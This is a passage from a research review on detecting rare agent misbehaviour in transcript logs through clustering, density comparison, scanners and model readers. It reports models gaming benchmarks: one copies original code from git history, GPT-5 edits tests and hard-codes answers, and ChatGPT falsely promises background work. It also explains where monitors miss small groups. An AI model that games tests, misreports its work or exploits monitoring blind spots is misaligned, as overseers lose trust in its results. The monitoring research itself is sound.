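The figures for uniform sampling match those expected by chance. For example, with 163 hits among 940 actions, the first hit should come up after about 5.7 actions.

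These positions apply only if the reader is already looking at the right group. A reader who doesn't know which model to suspect could take one action from each group in turn, and would need to read at most about 15 actions on Commit0, 15 on SWE-bench and 8 on ImpossibleBench. If only the target groups had misbehaved, a reader sampling uniformly from the whole log would need about 113, 89 and 112. The Commit0 figure of 113 is too high because other models used the git history there too, but Hodoscope probably keeps most of its advantage over uniform sampling.

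### The Commit0 discovery

In the Commit0 benchmark, an agent has to rewrite a real software project after most of its code has been removed. When Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it, the map showed a cluster of git operations that was much denser for MiniMax-M2.5 than for the other models. The agent was finding the original code in the project's git history and copying it, a loophole nobody had reported before.

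*Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) gives the account of the team that had run the models. The team fixed the problem by downloading each project without its history, then ran the models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
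| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

Every score is a multiple of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test has 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from eight solved tasks to three, and the other four models lost two each. A loss of two tasks could easily be ordinary variation between runs. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is much stronger, because it lost most of its score and took nearly four times as long once it had to write the code itself.

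Somebody reading MiniMax-M2.5's actions at random would have found a git-history lookup after about six, so this behaviour wasn't rare in the sense of the 20 transcripts. The lookups are hard to recognise as misbehaviour because reading the history is normal for a programmer. The map showed that one model did this far more often than 14 others on the same tasks. A better choice of landmarks would put such an action in front of a reader, but wouldn't show that it was odd.

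The other two case studies are rediscoveries. On SWE-bench, the map showed the small `git log` cluster mentioned in the first section. On ImpossibleBench, the clusters covered three of the four kinds of cheating described in *ImpossibleBench*: edited tests, special cases, and hidden variables that change a function's answer from one call to the next. Zhong and colleagues don't report a cluster for the fourth kind, overloading comparison operators so that any result counts as equal to the expected one. They say that each investigation took less than ten minutes and at most 12 actions. But two of the three researchers had also written *ImpossibleBench*, so they knew what GPT-5's cheating looked like, and a newcomer might need longer. This prior knowledge doesn't affect the positions in the table, because a fixed rule decided what counted as a hit.

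### Which parts of the method matter

Dropping the comparison between groups worsens the results most on ImpossibleBench, where the first hit moves from position 4 to 62. Without the comparison, the program favours the densest parts of the target group's own map. That works well enough on the other two logs, probably because the git lookups form a dense clump by themselves. On ImpossibleBench, many routine activities among GPT-5's 26,375 actions are denser than the test edits. The result there also varied widely between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 72.

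Summaries mattered most on SWE-bench. Clustering the raw text of each action instead put the first hit at position 31, no better than uniform sampling. The raw output of `git log` is full of names from the project, so clustering probably separated these actions by project. Replacing the summariser and embedder with weaker models from 2024 made little difference.

Distance-only sampling chooses actions far apart on the map and ignores density. Its average position is worse than uniform sampling's on all three logs, although Zhong and colleagues write that this happened on two. Each difference is only one to two standard errors, so none is strong evidence alone, but all three are in the same direction. This also fits the theory, since choosing the most distant items tends to select one-offs. However, the test measured distance on a t-SNE map, where large distances carry little information,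 so farthest-point sampling on the full embeddings might do better.

Zhong and colleagues fitted HDBSCAN to the comparison groups' points on the map, then ranked the target group's actions by how poorly they fitted any of the clusters. This test is easy to misread, because the usual way to use HDBSCAN is to cluster all the actions together and read the clusters. They also tried many minimum cluster sizes and kept the one that gave the best result on each log, which an analyst without labels couldn't do. The best sizes were 128, 2 and 256 (in the order of the table), so there was no good default either.

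Even with that help, HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on every log, and worse than uniform sampling on SWE-bench. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the ranking, which can't distinguish one-off actions from actions in a concentrated pattern, since both can fit the other groups' clusters poorly. Hodoscope's density difference can distinguish them, at least for large patterns, because it is high only where the target group has many actions. The comparison is therefore decent evidence for using density differences over outlier scores, but little evidence about whether HDBSCAN would find the same groups if it clustered the full embeddings.

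Hodoscope's list can lead a reader to the first case without showing the rest of the group. The first 20 actions in its order contain 5.6 hits on average for Commit0, but only 1.3 for SWE-bench and 1.2 for ImpossibleBench. The list is deliberately spread out, using a distance term that moves it to other regions after each choice. A reader who doesn't recognise the one case on the list may not see another unless they open the points around it.

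### How small a group could the map show?

The misbehaviour in these logs is common when counted by run instead of by action. According to *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed result and in 54% of those with conflicting tests. On Commit0, there were 163 lookups over what seem to be 16 runs, or about ten per run. Even when counted by action, the rarest target in Zhong and colleagues' test was about 170 times as common as a failure that appears once in each of the 20 transcripts.

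Taking half-samples, as Zhong and colleagues did, would make a group this small harder to find. Drawing half of the 10,000 transcripts leaves ten of the 20 on average, and between 6 and 14 in 96% of draws. The group almost never vanishes (about one draw in a million), but in 41% of draws it would be too small to form a cluster if HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size were ten. The three test logs still have about 82, 66 and 149 hits after halving, so the draw hardly affects them. Zhong and colleagues halved the data only to see how much the results vary, so a user would normally keep all of it.

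Smoothing is a more serious limit. The program sets the width of each bump to 1.06 × σ × n^(−1/5), where σ is the spread of the map and n is the number of actions in the group. Suppose the actions fill a round map evenly, except that the misbehaving ones sit together in one tight spot. They then raise their group's density at that spot by about 1.78 × s × n^(2/5) times the map's average density, where s is their share of the group. Chance also makes the estimated densities uneven, even if the groups behave identically. The next table shows both effects after halving, as percentages of the average density.

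| Log | Share of target group | Added density | Typical chance difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 360% | 15% |
| SWE-bench (iQuest) | 3.3% | 120% | 11% |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 90% | 10% |
| 20 items in one of ten groups of 1,000 | 2% | 43% | 15% |
| 20 items in a group of 10,000, compared with another 10,000 | 0.2% | 11% | 10% |

In the last row, the 20 could not be picked out from dozens of chance bumps of similar size. Even this is optimistic, because two models also differ in harmless ways, which adds real bumps to the random ones. Keeping the full log instead of half helps only slightly. The added density is then 14%, compared with a chance difference of 8%.

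The row above it is more encouraging. If all 20 come from one model, splitting the log by model raises their share tenfold and makes them barely visible. An analyst could also skip the map and check each item's 15 nearest neighbours in the full embedding. If a tight group of 20 comes entirely from one of two equally large sets of runs, each member's 15 neighbours all come from that set too. For an ordinary item, this would happen by chance about once in 33,000 cases. Real models have distinct habits, so the actual rate would be higher, but the check doesn't merge a group of 20 with the items around it.

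Zhong and colleagues think that finding misbehaviour in so few transcripts would probably take extra assumptions or some supervision.

### Choosing what to compare

Hodoscope needs at least two groups of runs, and a misbehaviour that is equally common in all of them produces no density difference. Comparing models could therefore miss the silent search failure, because the bug would affect every model that used the tool. Comparing runs from before and after an update to the tool would reveal it, but an analyst would first need a reason to try that.

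Choosing the groups therefore means guessing the cause, even though nobody has to name the behaviour. According to the tool's documentation from Zhong and colleagues, users can group runs by any recorded field, such as model, task or score, so trying several groupings is easy. But each new comparison also produces new harmless differences that somebody has to read.

In ImpossibleBench, the same model worked on the original tasks and on versions altered to provoke cheating, so the two sets of logs differ only in whether the agent had a reason to misbehave. Few developers have such a good comparison.

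Most logs record whether a run passed. *Gym-Anything* (2026), which turns ordinary software into test environments for agents, used a language model to describe 15 recurring patterns, then compared passed and failed runs. Obstacles such as failed logins and unreachable services took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in passed ones. Agents gave up on the graphical interface and switched to other tools in 38% of failed runs and 19% of passed ones. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains a model on the agent's internal activations from successful runs only, then flags the steps in failed runs that deviate from the normal pattern.

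Learning what is normal from successful runs works for catching honest failures. But an agent that cheats and passes counts as a success, so the model would learn its cheating as normal. Comparing passed and failed runs in both directions is safer here, because it can also show what is unusually common among the runs that passed.

Language models acting as judges also do better when they can compare transcripts. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave judges 517 synthetic coding transcripts, 249 of them harmless, either singly or in sets of five or ten. The best judge, GPT-5.2, improved from 45% on single transcripts to 63% on sets (an F1 score averaged over the harmless and cheating classes). The judges were also better at naming the kind of cheating when 90% of a set was harmless than when only 25%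 was.

One cheating transcript in ten is far more common than the 20 in 10,000 of the running example, so this result does not show that rarity helps. If an analyst splits the 10,000 transcripts into random sets of ten, only about 2% of sets contain any of the 20, and about one in 6,000 contains two. In nearly every set that contains a failure, the judge would have to recognise it from a single case. Building the sets from similar transcripts would bring several of the 20 together, though that depends on the embedding having placed them close together.

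### Turning a discovery into a scanner

Once a person has found a behaviour, a scanner can look for it in the rest of the logs. Zhong and colleagues tried this by adding six examples from their ImpossibleBench clusters to the instructions of a language model that checks whole transcripts for cheating. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.68 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.68 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1. AUC is the chance that a cheating transcript gets a higher suspicion score than an honest one.

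GPT-5.4-mini's score, already at 0.97, fell to 0.93. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, its detection rate dropped from 86% to 58%. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the examples narrowed the model's attention to the patterns they showed. A team with a strong scanner should probably test such examples before adding them, or run a separate scanner for the new behaviour and leave the general one unchanged.

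### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have compared spectral, Nyström and density methods on agent transcripts with planted groups of known size. Hodoscope's evaluation has known targets but doesn't vary how rare they are. All its methods except uniform sampling work on the same kind of two-dimensional map, and the tool has no spectral or Nyström option. So the earlier sections' results on small groups, landmarks and extensions remain untested on agent transcripts.

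Several studies meet some of the requirements for such a test. Deshpande and colleagues control the proportion of cheating transcripts, but they test judges, and their sets contain at most ten transcripts. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) used a language model to insert illogical steps into valid sequences of tool calls, to test a detector that examines one run at a time. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) comes closest in how it produces its cases. It changed task environments and prompts so that agents would run into specific problems, because natural transcripts contained too few, but it used these runs only to develop scanners.

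Changing the environment seems better than having a language model write the bad transcripts, which can share details unrelated to the misbehaviour. *AgentDrift* (2026) is a benchmark of agents hijacked by instructions hidden in tool outputs. Of its 7,036 planted texts, 99.7% are unique, but 29% mention an address in the same invented internet domain. A clustering method could group many of the transcripts by that domain name without capturing anything about the hijacking.

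A useful experiment could look like this:

1. Take about 10,000 real transcripts, then summarise and embed them once. Zhong and colleagues paid about $35 for 11,855 actions, so 300,000 would cost roughly $900. Neubig says the full traces behind the OpenHands Index are public, which could provide part of the log.
2. Produce a pool of affected runs by breaking something in the environment, for example with a search tool that silently fails on regular expressions. Run the same models on the same tasks with a working tool, and start with those runs in the log.
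3. Swap in 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 affected runs for their working counterparts. Otherwise a method could find the group by its tasks. Vary whether the affected runs come from one model or several, and add one-offs in half of the trials.
4. Give every method the same embeddings and fix all settings beforehand. The list should include spectral clustering on the full graph, Nyström versions with uniform, ridge leverage and Cholesky landmarks, HDBSCAN on the full embeddings, and Hodoscope with and without a comparison group.
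5. Record how often some cluster contains at least half of the planted runs and consists mostly of them, and how many transcripts a reader opens before reaching the third planted run. Repeat everything with nothing planted, to count false leads.

With 100 random plantings per setting, the standard error of a success rate is at most five percentage points. The experiment should also record which step causes each failure. If the summaries of the 20 planted logs leave out the empty search results, the summarising step caused the failure, not the clustering. If the summaries mention them but no landmark is drawn from those 20 logs, the sampling step caused it.

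A much easier first step would be to remove transcripts from the existing iQuest log until only 20 of the 132 git-history actions are left, and then run Hodoscope again. Uniform sampling would need up to about 185 actions to reach the first one. If Hodoscope still reaches one in three or four, the smoothing calculation above is too pessimistic.

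## How published pipelines treat small groups

Without such an experiment, the best alternative is to work out from the design of existing pipelines what would happen to a group of 20 transcripts. The papers describe their settings in detail but seldom include measurements of what those settings missed. Most of the pipelines weren't built to find rare failures, so a choice that would lose the 20 transcripts may have been reasonable for its purpose.

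### Spectral clustering of agent steps

*Trace2Tower* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies spectral clustering to agent runs to find reusable skills rather than failures. The program learns from old runs which sequences of steps tend to work, then gives these to an agent as advice. The main test used 1,240 runs of text-based household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it away.

The program first joins consecutive steps with the same local purpose into events. It replaces specific objects with types, so the same operation on an apple and on a mug can count as one kind of event. Each kind of event is a node in the graph. Two nodes get a link only if one event directly followed the other in at least one run, so similar wording alone never links them. For successful runs, the link has the strength

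A⁺ = ω × (s × t⁺ × o⁺)^(1/3)

with these parts:

- s is the similarity of the two events' embeddings, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- t⁺ is how often, in successful runs, the first event leads to the second and not to something else.
- o⁺ is the geometric mean of the two events' success rates, slightly smoothed.
- ω is c/(1 + c), where c counts how often the transition occurred in any run.

A⁻ is the same quantity for failed runs, and the final weight is (A⁺)²/(A⁺ + A⁻).

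This formula hardly reduces the weight of rare transitions, because a transition that occurred 20 times still has an ω of 0.95, and t⁺ is a share, not a count. It does reduce the weight of transitions that occur in failed runs. Suppose one event always leads to another, and the pair occurs in 20 runs. If only two of those runs succeeded, the link has 18% of the weight it would have if all 20 had succeeded. If none succeeded, the weight is zero.

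The spectral part then works as follows:

1. Average the weights in both directions and compute the normalised graph Laplacian.
2. Split the graph into its connected pieces. An isolated node becomes a group by itself, and a piece of two nodes stays together as one group.
3. In each larger piece, with m nodes, compute all eigenvalues and choose the r between 2 and m − 1 with the largest gap between eigenvalue r and the next one.
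4. Keep eigenvectors 2 to r, rescale each row to length 1, and run k-means with r clusters.

Treating each piece separately is good for small groups, because a disconnected group doesn't need to show up in the first eigenvectors computed for the whole log. Unlike HDBSCAN's minimum size, the three-node limit doesn't delete anything. Each node is a kind of event, not a run, so 20 identical search failures could be a single node.

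Two other rules are less helpful. Because r is at least 2, a piece with three or more nodes normally splits into at least two groups, even if all its events belong together. When a rare group has links to a larger piece, the program keeps the group's eigenvector only if the largest gap comes after it.

If the silent search failure occurred only in failed runs, it would lose all its links and become a group by itself. A failure made up of several events, such as an empty search, a retry and a wrong conclusion, would split into one group per event. An analyst looking for failures could swap A⁺ and A⁻ to keep the links typical of failed runs, but this would suppress the behaviour of an agent that cheats and passes.

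The reported counts don't fit these rules well. The log had 3,764 kinds of events, and agents without the learned skills succeeded on only 46% of the test tasks, so many events probably occurred only in failed runs. Each of these should have become its own group, but Sun and colleagues report just 39 groups, with an average of 352 event segments each. Perhaps the count leaves out isolated events. The learned skills raised the success rate to 87%, which is good evidence that the graph captures useful routines, but it doesn't show whether small groups survived.

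### Fixed numbers of clusters

Many pipelines set the number of clusters in advance. *PARLEY* (2026), which tests how well language models solve puzzles together, sorts descriptions of the models' failures into three categories and then splits each category in two, regardless of how many distinct kinds of failure it contains.

*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds tests from recorded sessions of two agents in real use, Claude Code for programming and OpenClaw for general tasks. To get an overview, the researchers had a language model write one phrase for each session's domain and one for its type of task, then clustered the phrases with k-means. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) clustered the sentences an agent wrote while reasoning about its next move in a grid world. They used the model's internal activations as embeddings.

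| Pipeline | Items | Clusters | Average cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PARLEY* | 1,621 failure descriptions | 6 | 270 |
| Min and colleagues | 10,000 sessions per agent | 20 | 500 |
| Okcu and colleagues | 25,000 sentences | 12 | 2,083 |

An average cluster size of 500 doesn't rule out a cluster of 20, but k-means would form one that small only if its members were very far from everything else.

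The clusters in *TraceDance* describe what users wanted, not what agents did wrong. To find bad behaviour, Min and colleagues had a fast language model read the same number of sessions per agent and list possible problems. A stronger model then grouped equivalent findings. The researchers picked recurring groups that a program could locate from recorded events, and ended up with 28 families. A problem that the first model listed only once or twice could easily be excluded for not recurring, although the paper gives no minimum count.

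Vague labels can also hide a small group. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) uses k-means to sort failed conversations between cooperating models into 16 clusters, and forbids words such as "verify", "share" and "communicate" in the cluster names. Banning these words is an easy way to get specific labels, since "agents failed to communicate" could describe almost any of these failures.

*Taxi* runs k-means on every step, so sampling can't remove the 20 failed searches before clustering. But when new runs arrive, the basic version assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster. A failure that first appears after an update therefore joins an old cluster, much as an unsampled group is assigned to ordinary landmarks. The system also lets a coding agent run k-means again inside one cluster. If the 20 failed searches are in a cluster of 400 steps, they make up 5% of the data being clustered,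 so reclustering within a cluster seems more promising than raising the overall number of clusters.

### Too many clusters, then merging

*Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* explicitly assumes that failures are rare, on the grounds that anyone would notice frequent ones by looking. A language model summarises the user's goal in each conversation, and k-means groups the embedded summaries into deliberately too many clusters. After that, the method merges clusters:

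1. A language model describes each cluster.
2. The program finds the two clusters with the most similar descriptions.
3. The model reads ten summaries from each of them, plus ten from other clusters, and decides whether to merge the two.
4. After a merger, the model writes a new description. The process stops when none of the remaining clusters can merge.

Merging doesn't directly depend on cluster size, which helps small groups. A cluster of 20 gets one description, just like a cluster of 2,000, and the model reads half of its members before deciding. However, merging can't separate what k-means initially grouped together, so the initial number of clusters limits how many groups the method can find. The model might also merge "search for a pattern in the code" with "search the code" and lose the distinction that matters.

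These clusters represent goals, and a second method looks for failures. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions* trains a small language model on conversations that mostly reached their goal, with a marker at the end of each. If the model predicts the end marker after a new conversation, the conversation counts as complete. Otherwise the model generates likely next turns, which can show what the agent left undone.

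The model was right 98% of the time on a mixture of database, terminal and question-answering tasks, but only 47% of the time on programming conversations, probably because another follow-up question is always plausible. The incomplete examples were ordinary conversations cut short, and they were far more common in the test than failures are assumed to be in practice. An error rate of 2% on ordinary runs would give about 200 false alarms in a log of 10,000 runs with 20 failures. The silent search failure might not be flagged, because a run that ends with a confident "not found" looks complete.

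### Minimum sizes and noise labels

When Okcu and colleagues tried HDBSCAN on their reasoning sentences, it labelled 77.1% of them as noise. They chose k-means with 12 clusters instead, partly because it assigns every sentence to a cluster. This makes sense because they wanted to compare how often different kinds of sentence occur before and after the agent settles on a move.

HDBSCAN's clusters were better separated locally, so it may have found small, tight groups that k-means merged into larger clusters. But it labelled three quarters of the data as noise, which is almost as unhelpful as one huge cluster to an analyst looking for a rare failure.

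In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) try to predict from an agent's steps whether a run will succeed. For each task they collect up to 50 runs, cluster all the steps with HDBSCAN at a minimum cluster size of five, and pool the unassigned steps into a single outlier state. Each run then becomes a sequence of states. Simple classifiers trained on these sequences reached an AUC of up to 0.95, so pooling the unassigned steps does little harm to the predictions. But four steps that share a failure are too few to form a cluster, so they end up in the same state as every one-off step.

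Clustering each task separately also changes what counts as small. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts consist of 50 runs on each of 200 tasks. If the 20 failures are spread over the tasks at random, hardly any task has more than one or two. With one failed step per failed run, no task is likely to reach the minimum of five. If all 20 failures come from one task, they affect 40% of its runs and are easy to find.

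*ProbeLLM* (2026) also uses HDBSCAN on failures and marks the outliers as noise. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a language model judges whether a cluster is too small, with no numeric minimum. Its instructions are to leave a cluster unlabelled if it is "too small to support a label" and, in a later prompt, not to keep "tiny one-off labels". Two runs of the same prompt could therefore treat a group of 20 differently, and the settings would not show where the limit was.

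*ProbeAgent* keeps splitting groups of failures until each group is consistent or contains a single failure. A language model then describes the group, and the program accepts the description only if it fits every member and none of the most similar failures outside the group. Otherwise the group stays unresolved. This protects small groups well, but the method starts from a list of diagnosed failures, which leaves out any that nobody has recognised.

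### Clustering only a sample

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, looked for unexpected effects of training in OLMo 2, an open language model. Their data are chat prompts and training examples, not agent logs. Each training example pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one. For each prompt, they computed the difference in the model's internal activations between the answers given before and after training. For each example, they computed the same kind of difference between its two answers. They then took a random sample of 350 prompts and 350 examples, measured how similar each prompt's difference was to each example's, and used these similarities to cluster both the prompts and the examples.

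One cluster revealed a behaviour the researchers hadn't been looking for. After training, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if the user added a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. It did so in 7.6% of attempts on 120 such prompts. The researchers then checked this finding more thoroughly than most clustering studies do, by removing the 30,000 training examples most closely associated with the behaviour and retraining the model. The rate fell to 2.9%.

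However, the sample included only 350 of the 378,341 training examples, so a group needs about 5,400 examples to have five in the sample on average. The heatmap also leaves out every prompt whose similarity to all the sampled examples is 0.4 or lower. A prompt that reveals a rare behaviour can therefore be left out, even if it was sampled, because the few training examples that caused the behaviour were not.

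Xiao and Aranguri drew eight more samples, each with 500 prompts and 500 examples, to check that the clusters weren't accidents of sampling, and they found the same clusters again. This is good evidence that those clusters are real, but there is less than a 1% chance that any of the eight samples would include two or more members of a group of 20 examples. Xiao and Aranguri acknowledge that they list only the most prominent patterns.

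Other pipelines take much larger samples and could still miss small groups. Okcu and colleagues clustered 25,000 of 153,622 sentences, so their sample would include about three sentences from a group of 20. Min and colleagues used 10,000 of 177,481 OpenClaw sessions to discover bad behaviours. If a behaviour occurred in 20 of those 177,481 sessions, there was a 31% chance that the sample included none of them.

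Filters can remove a group more reliably than random sampling does. Gill and colleagues ran each task in a customer-service benchmark ten times. They needed both successes and failures to train their predictor, so they dropped the tasks where all ten runs had the same outcome, which left 200 of 278. But if a broken tool makes every run of a task fail, this filter drops the task, along with its evidence that the tool is broken.

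### Searching for a described behaviour

Another kind of tool avoids these limits by searching for a behaviour the analyst can describe. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, lets users ask questions about agent transcripts. *Taxi* counts it among the products that use a language model to read every transcript, or a sample if reading them all costs too much.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* is built around scanners. According to NIST, the US standards agency, the UK AI Security Institute developed it in close cooperation with Meridian Labs. Meridian Labs gives an introductory example, a yes-or-no question about whether the agent appears to solve the task in a way the user didn't intend, but warns that this isn't a good prompt for real use. *Running Scout Scans*, by the evaluation organisation METR, lists scanners for reward hacking, sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) and broken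 test environments.

A scanner classifies each transcript separately, so it can find a behaviour that occurs in 20 transcripts as easily as one that occurs in 2,000, if it processes every transcript. Its accuracy depends on the description of the behaviour. A scanner for broken environments could in principle catch the silent search failure, but only if the model detects that the text the search failed to find was there.

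In its final step, *TraceDance* combines both kinds of search to keep the cost down. A program looks for simple signs of the behaviour in all the sessions set aside for building tests, and a language model reads only the matches. Even this search has a minimum group size, because by default a behaviour needs at least five valid cases to become a test.

One search looked for agents that installed a new software package and used it without adding it to the project's list of dependencies. The first version required the agent to edit the list later, so it missed those that never did. It matched three sessions, and a corrected version matched 32. A search may find only a few cases because the behaviour is rare or because the search describes it incorrectly.

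## What organisations have found in logs from real use and testing

AI developers and a government institute have searched their own logs for unexpected behaviour and published some of the results. In each case it matters whether the behaviour was found by clustering, a classifier, a model reader (a language model that reads transcripts and comments on them) or a person.

### What Clio found in 2024

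Anthropic's Clio is the best-documented use of clustering on real conversations. According to Tamkin and colleagues, Claude answers set questions about each sampled conversation, such as what task the user wants done. Clio then embeds the answers to one question, clusters them with k-means, labels the clusters and sorts them under broader headings. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To validate Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category. Random guessing would get 5% right, which suggests about 20 categories with almost 1,000 chats each. This is good evidence that Clio works for common topics, but an overall accuracy score would barely change if Clio misclassified every chat in a group of 20.

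In real traffic, Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together, and removed them. In another large cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Clio also found a lot of suspicious traffic from several accounts, which turned out to be people reselling access to Claude.

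Clustering found all three first, and people then confirmed them. A scanner that checks conversations one at a time would probably have missed the keyword network, since each request was harmless by itself. But all three involved a lot of traffic, so they are weak evidence of how well clustering finds groups as small as the 20 transcripts.

Researchers also used Clio to find patterns in the errors of Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and often flagged harmless chats about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures.

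Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is "not useful for identifying rare" patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't be used to prove that a behaviour is absent.

### A sample of 250,000 conversations

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each study used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's conversations came from the coding agent Claude Code, and the others came from the chat service Claude.ai. The researchers wrote the questions but received only cluster descriptions and counts, not the conversations themselves.

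The questions in the pilot were mostly about common behaviour, such as what work people hand over to Claude, so it didn't test whether the tool can find rare failures.

Anthropic staff read every cluster description before sharing it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the proportion of descriptions they redacted or removed.

| Study | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
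|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

The Oxford figures leave out one question. Anthropic withheld all the results for that question because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters. Staff shared most descriptions of misuse but redacted those that explained how users had got around Claude's safeguards.

In all three studies the affected clusters were larger than average, so this review wasn't the main reason small groups disappeared. They disappear earlier, when the program drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. Anthropic also merges some undersized clusters, so a released cluster can combine unrelated activities under one description.

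If a behaviour occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 contains 2.5 cases on average, and about 8% of such samples contain none. Even two or three cases are unlikely to meet a minimum cluster size set to protect privacy. The next table shows how the minimum limits what a sample of this size can reveal. The minimums are examples, not Anthropic's settings.

| Minimum conversations per cluster | Rarest behaviour with a 95% chance of reaching it |
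|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 83,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 50 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 500 | 1 in 470 |

These figures assume that k-means puts every case into one cluster, so the real limits are worse. A failure as common as the running example's (20 in 10,000) would produce about 500 cases, well above a minimum of 100.

### Privacy against rare behaviour

The minimum exists because a description of a very small group can expose its members even without names. Anthropic gives the example of learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable local congregation. Removing a small category doesn't always hide it. If a cluster of 100 conversations has 70% with low frustration and 29% with medium, a reader can work out that the remaining conversation had high frustration.

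Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's clusters. They couldn't identify anyone, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description repeated phrases specific to that project. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy violation, since the link doesn't identify a person or small group. Anthropic still plans to raise the minimum sizes substantially and make descriptions less likely to repeat distinctive phrases.

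Both changes would make tool failures harder to find. The silent search failure comes from a single tool, and a phrase specific to that tool could lead an analyst to the bug. If only a few dozen people use the tool, a higher minimum would hide the group completely. But people discuss illness and bankruptcy with Claude, and an outside researcher's interest in rare bugs is a weak reason to expose their conversations.

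For the safety runs that Tamkin and colleagues describe, Anthropic turned off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised employees could trace results back to accounts. Anthropic can therefore look for clusters that outside researchers never see, and the public depends on it to report them. As a compromise, outsiders could propose a search, and authorised staff could inspect the small clusters and publish only what is safe to share. Outsiders would still have to trust the staff's judgement about what to leave out.

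### Questions that create problems

A badly worded question can also produce clusters of failures that never happened. If Claude is asked what it did wrong in each conversation, it will name something, even when it behaved well. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about users' attitudes to running, and might decide that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer sitting down.

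The labels can make this worse. The labelling prompt slightly favours clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to exaggerate small faults, so a correct answer without caveats may end up in a cluster about overconfidence. Tamkin and colleagues found that about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster's description, but they measured this for clusters about topics, and Anthropic warns against applying the figure to clusters about Claude's behaviour.

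It recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or running a classifier first and clustering only the conversations it flags. Suppose 25 of 250,000 conversations contain a serious problem, and the classifier catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the rest. About 22 real cases and 2,500 false alarms remain. This raises the share of real cases from 0.01% to 0.9%, so clustering is much more likely to find them. However, a narrow classifier discards any problem it wasn't built to recognise.

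Clio's users had already tried a broader filter, which selects conversations by subject and doesn't require anyone to name the misbehaviour. After Anthropic's October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, they had Claude pick out the conversations where the model did this, and clustered only those. Before the US elections that year, they did the same with conversations about politics.

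Mistakes in the questions are hard to catch because the researchers can't read the conversations. The pilot's partners could test their wording on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and Anthropic found that some questions worked well there but gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic recommends using classifiers with fixed categories, rather than clusters, to count how often something happens, because cluster boundaries change from run to run.

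### The AI Security Institute's test transcripts

Test logs raise fewer privacy problems, so researchers can read the transcripts. The AI Security Institute analysed hacking transcripts covering an average of ten attempts by each model at each task. The analysis began with features the researchers had chosen to measure, such as message length and type, rather than with clusters.

This analysis revealed the refusals and resignations mentioned earlier, along with two other problems. One agent triggered its provider's policy-violation classifier in 30% of attempts, which was the first sign of that problem. Two other agents were told to call a tool on every turn but did so less than half the time.

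None of these problems was rare. Each model made 710 attempts, so a refusal rate of 10% means about 71 refusals. But if one model had refused only one task, the refusals would have appeared in at most ten transcripts, or 0.16% of the log. Those transcripts would be easy to find by comparing models task by task, but much harder to find by clustering the whole log.

### OpenAI's model readers

OpenAI uses models to read ChatGPT conversations and look for misbehaviour before any clustering. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes the process. The models search for signs that the user's mood is getting worse, then judge whether ChatGPT did something that might have caused it. The system then clusters their diagnoses.

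In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete selected data, and the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user complained that all the data was gone. In another, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. The users noticed these failures first, and OpenAI learned of them through the model reader.

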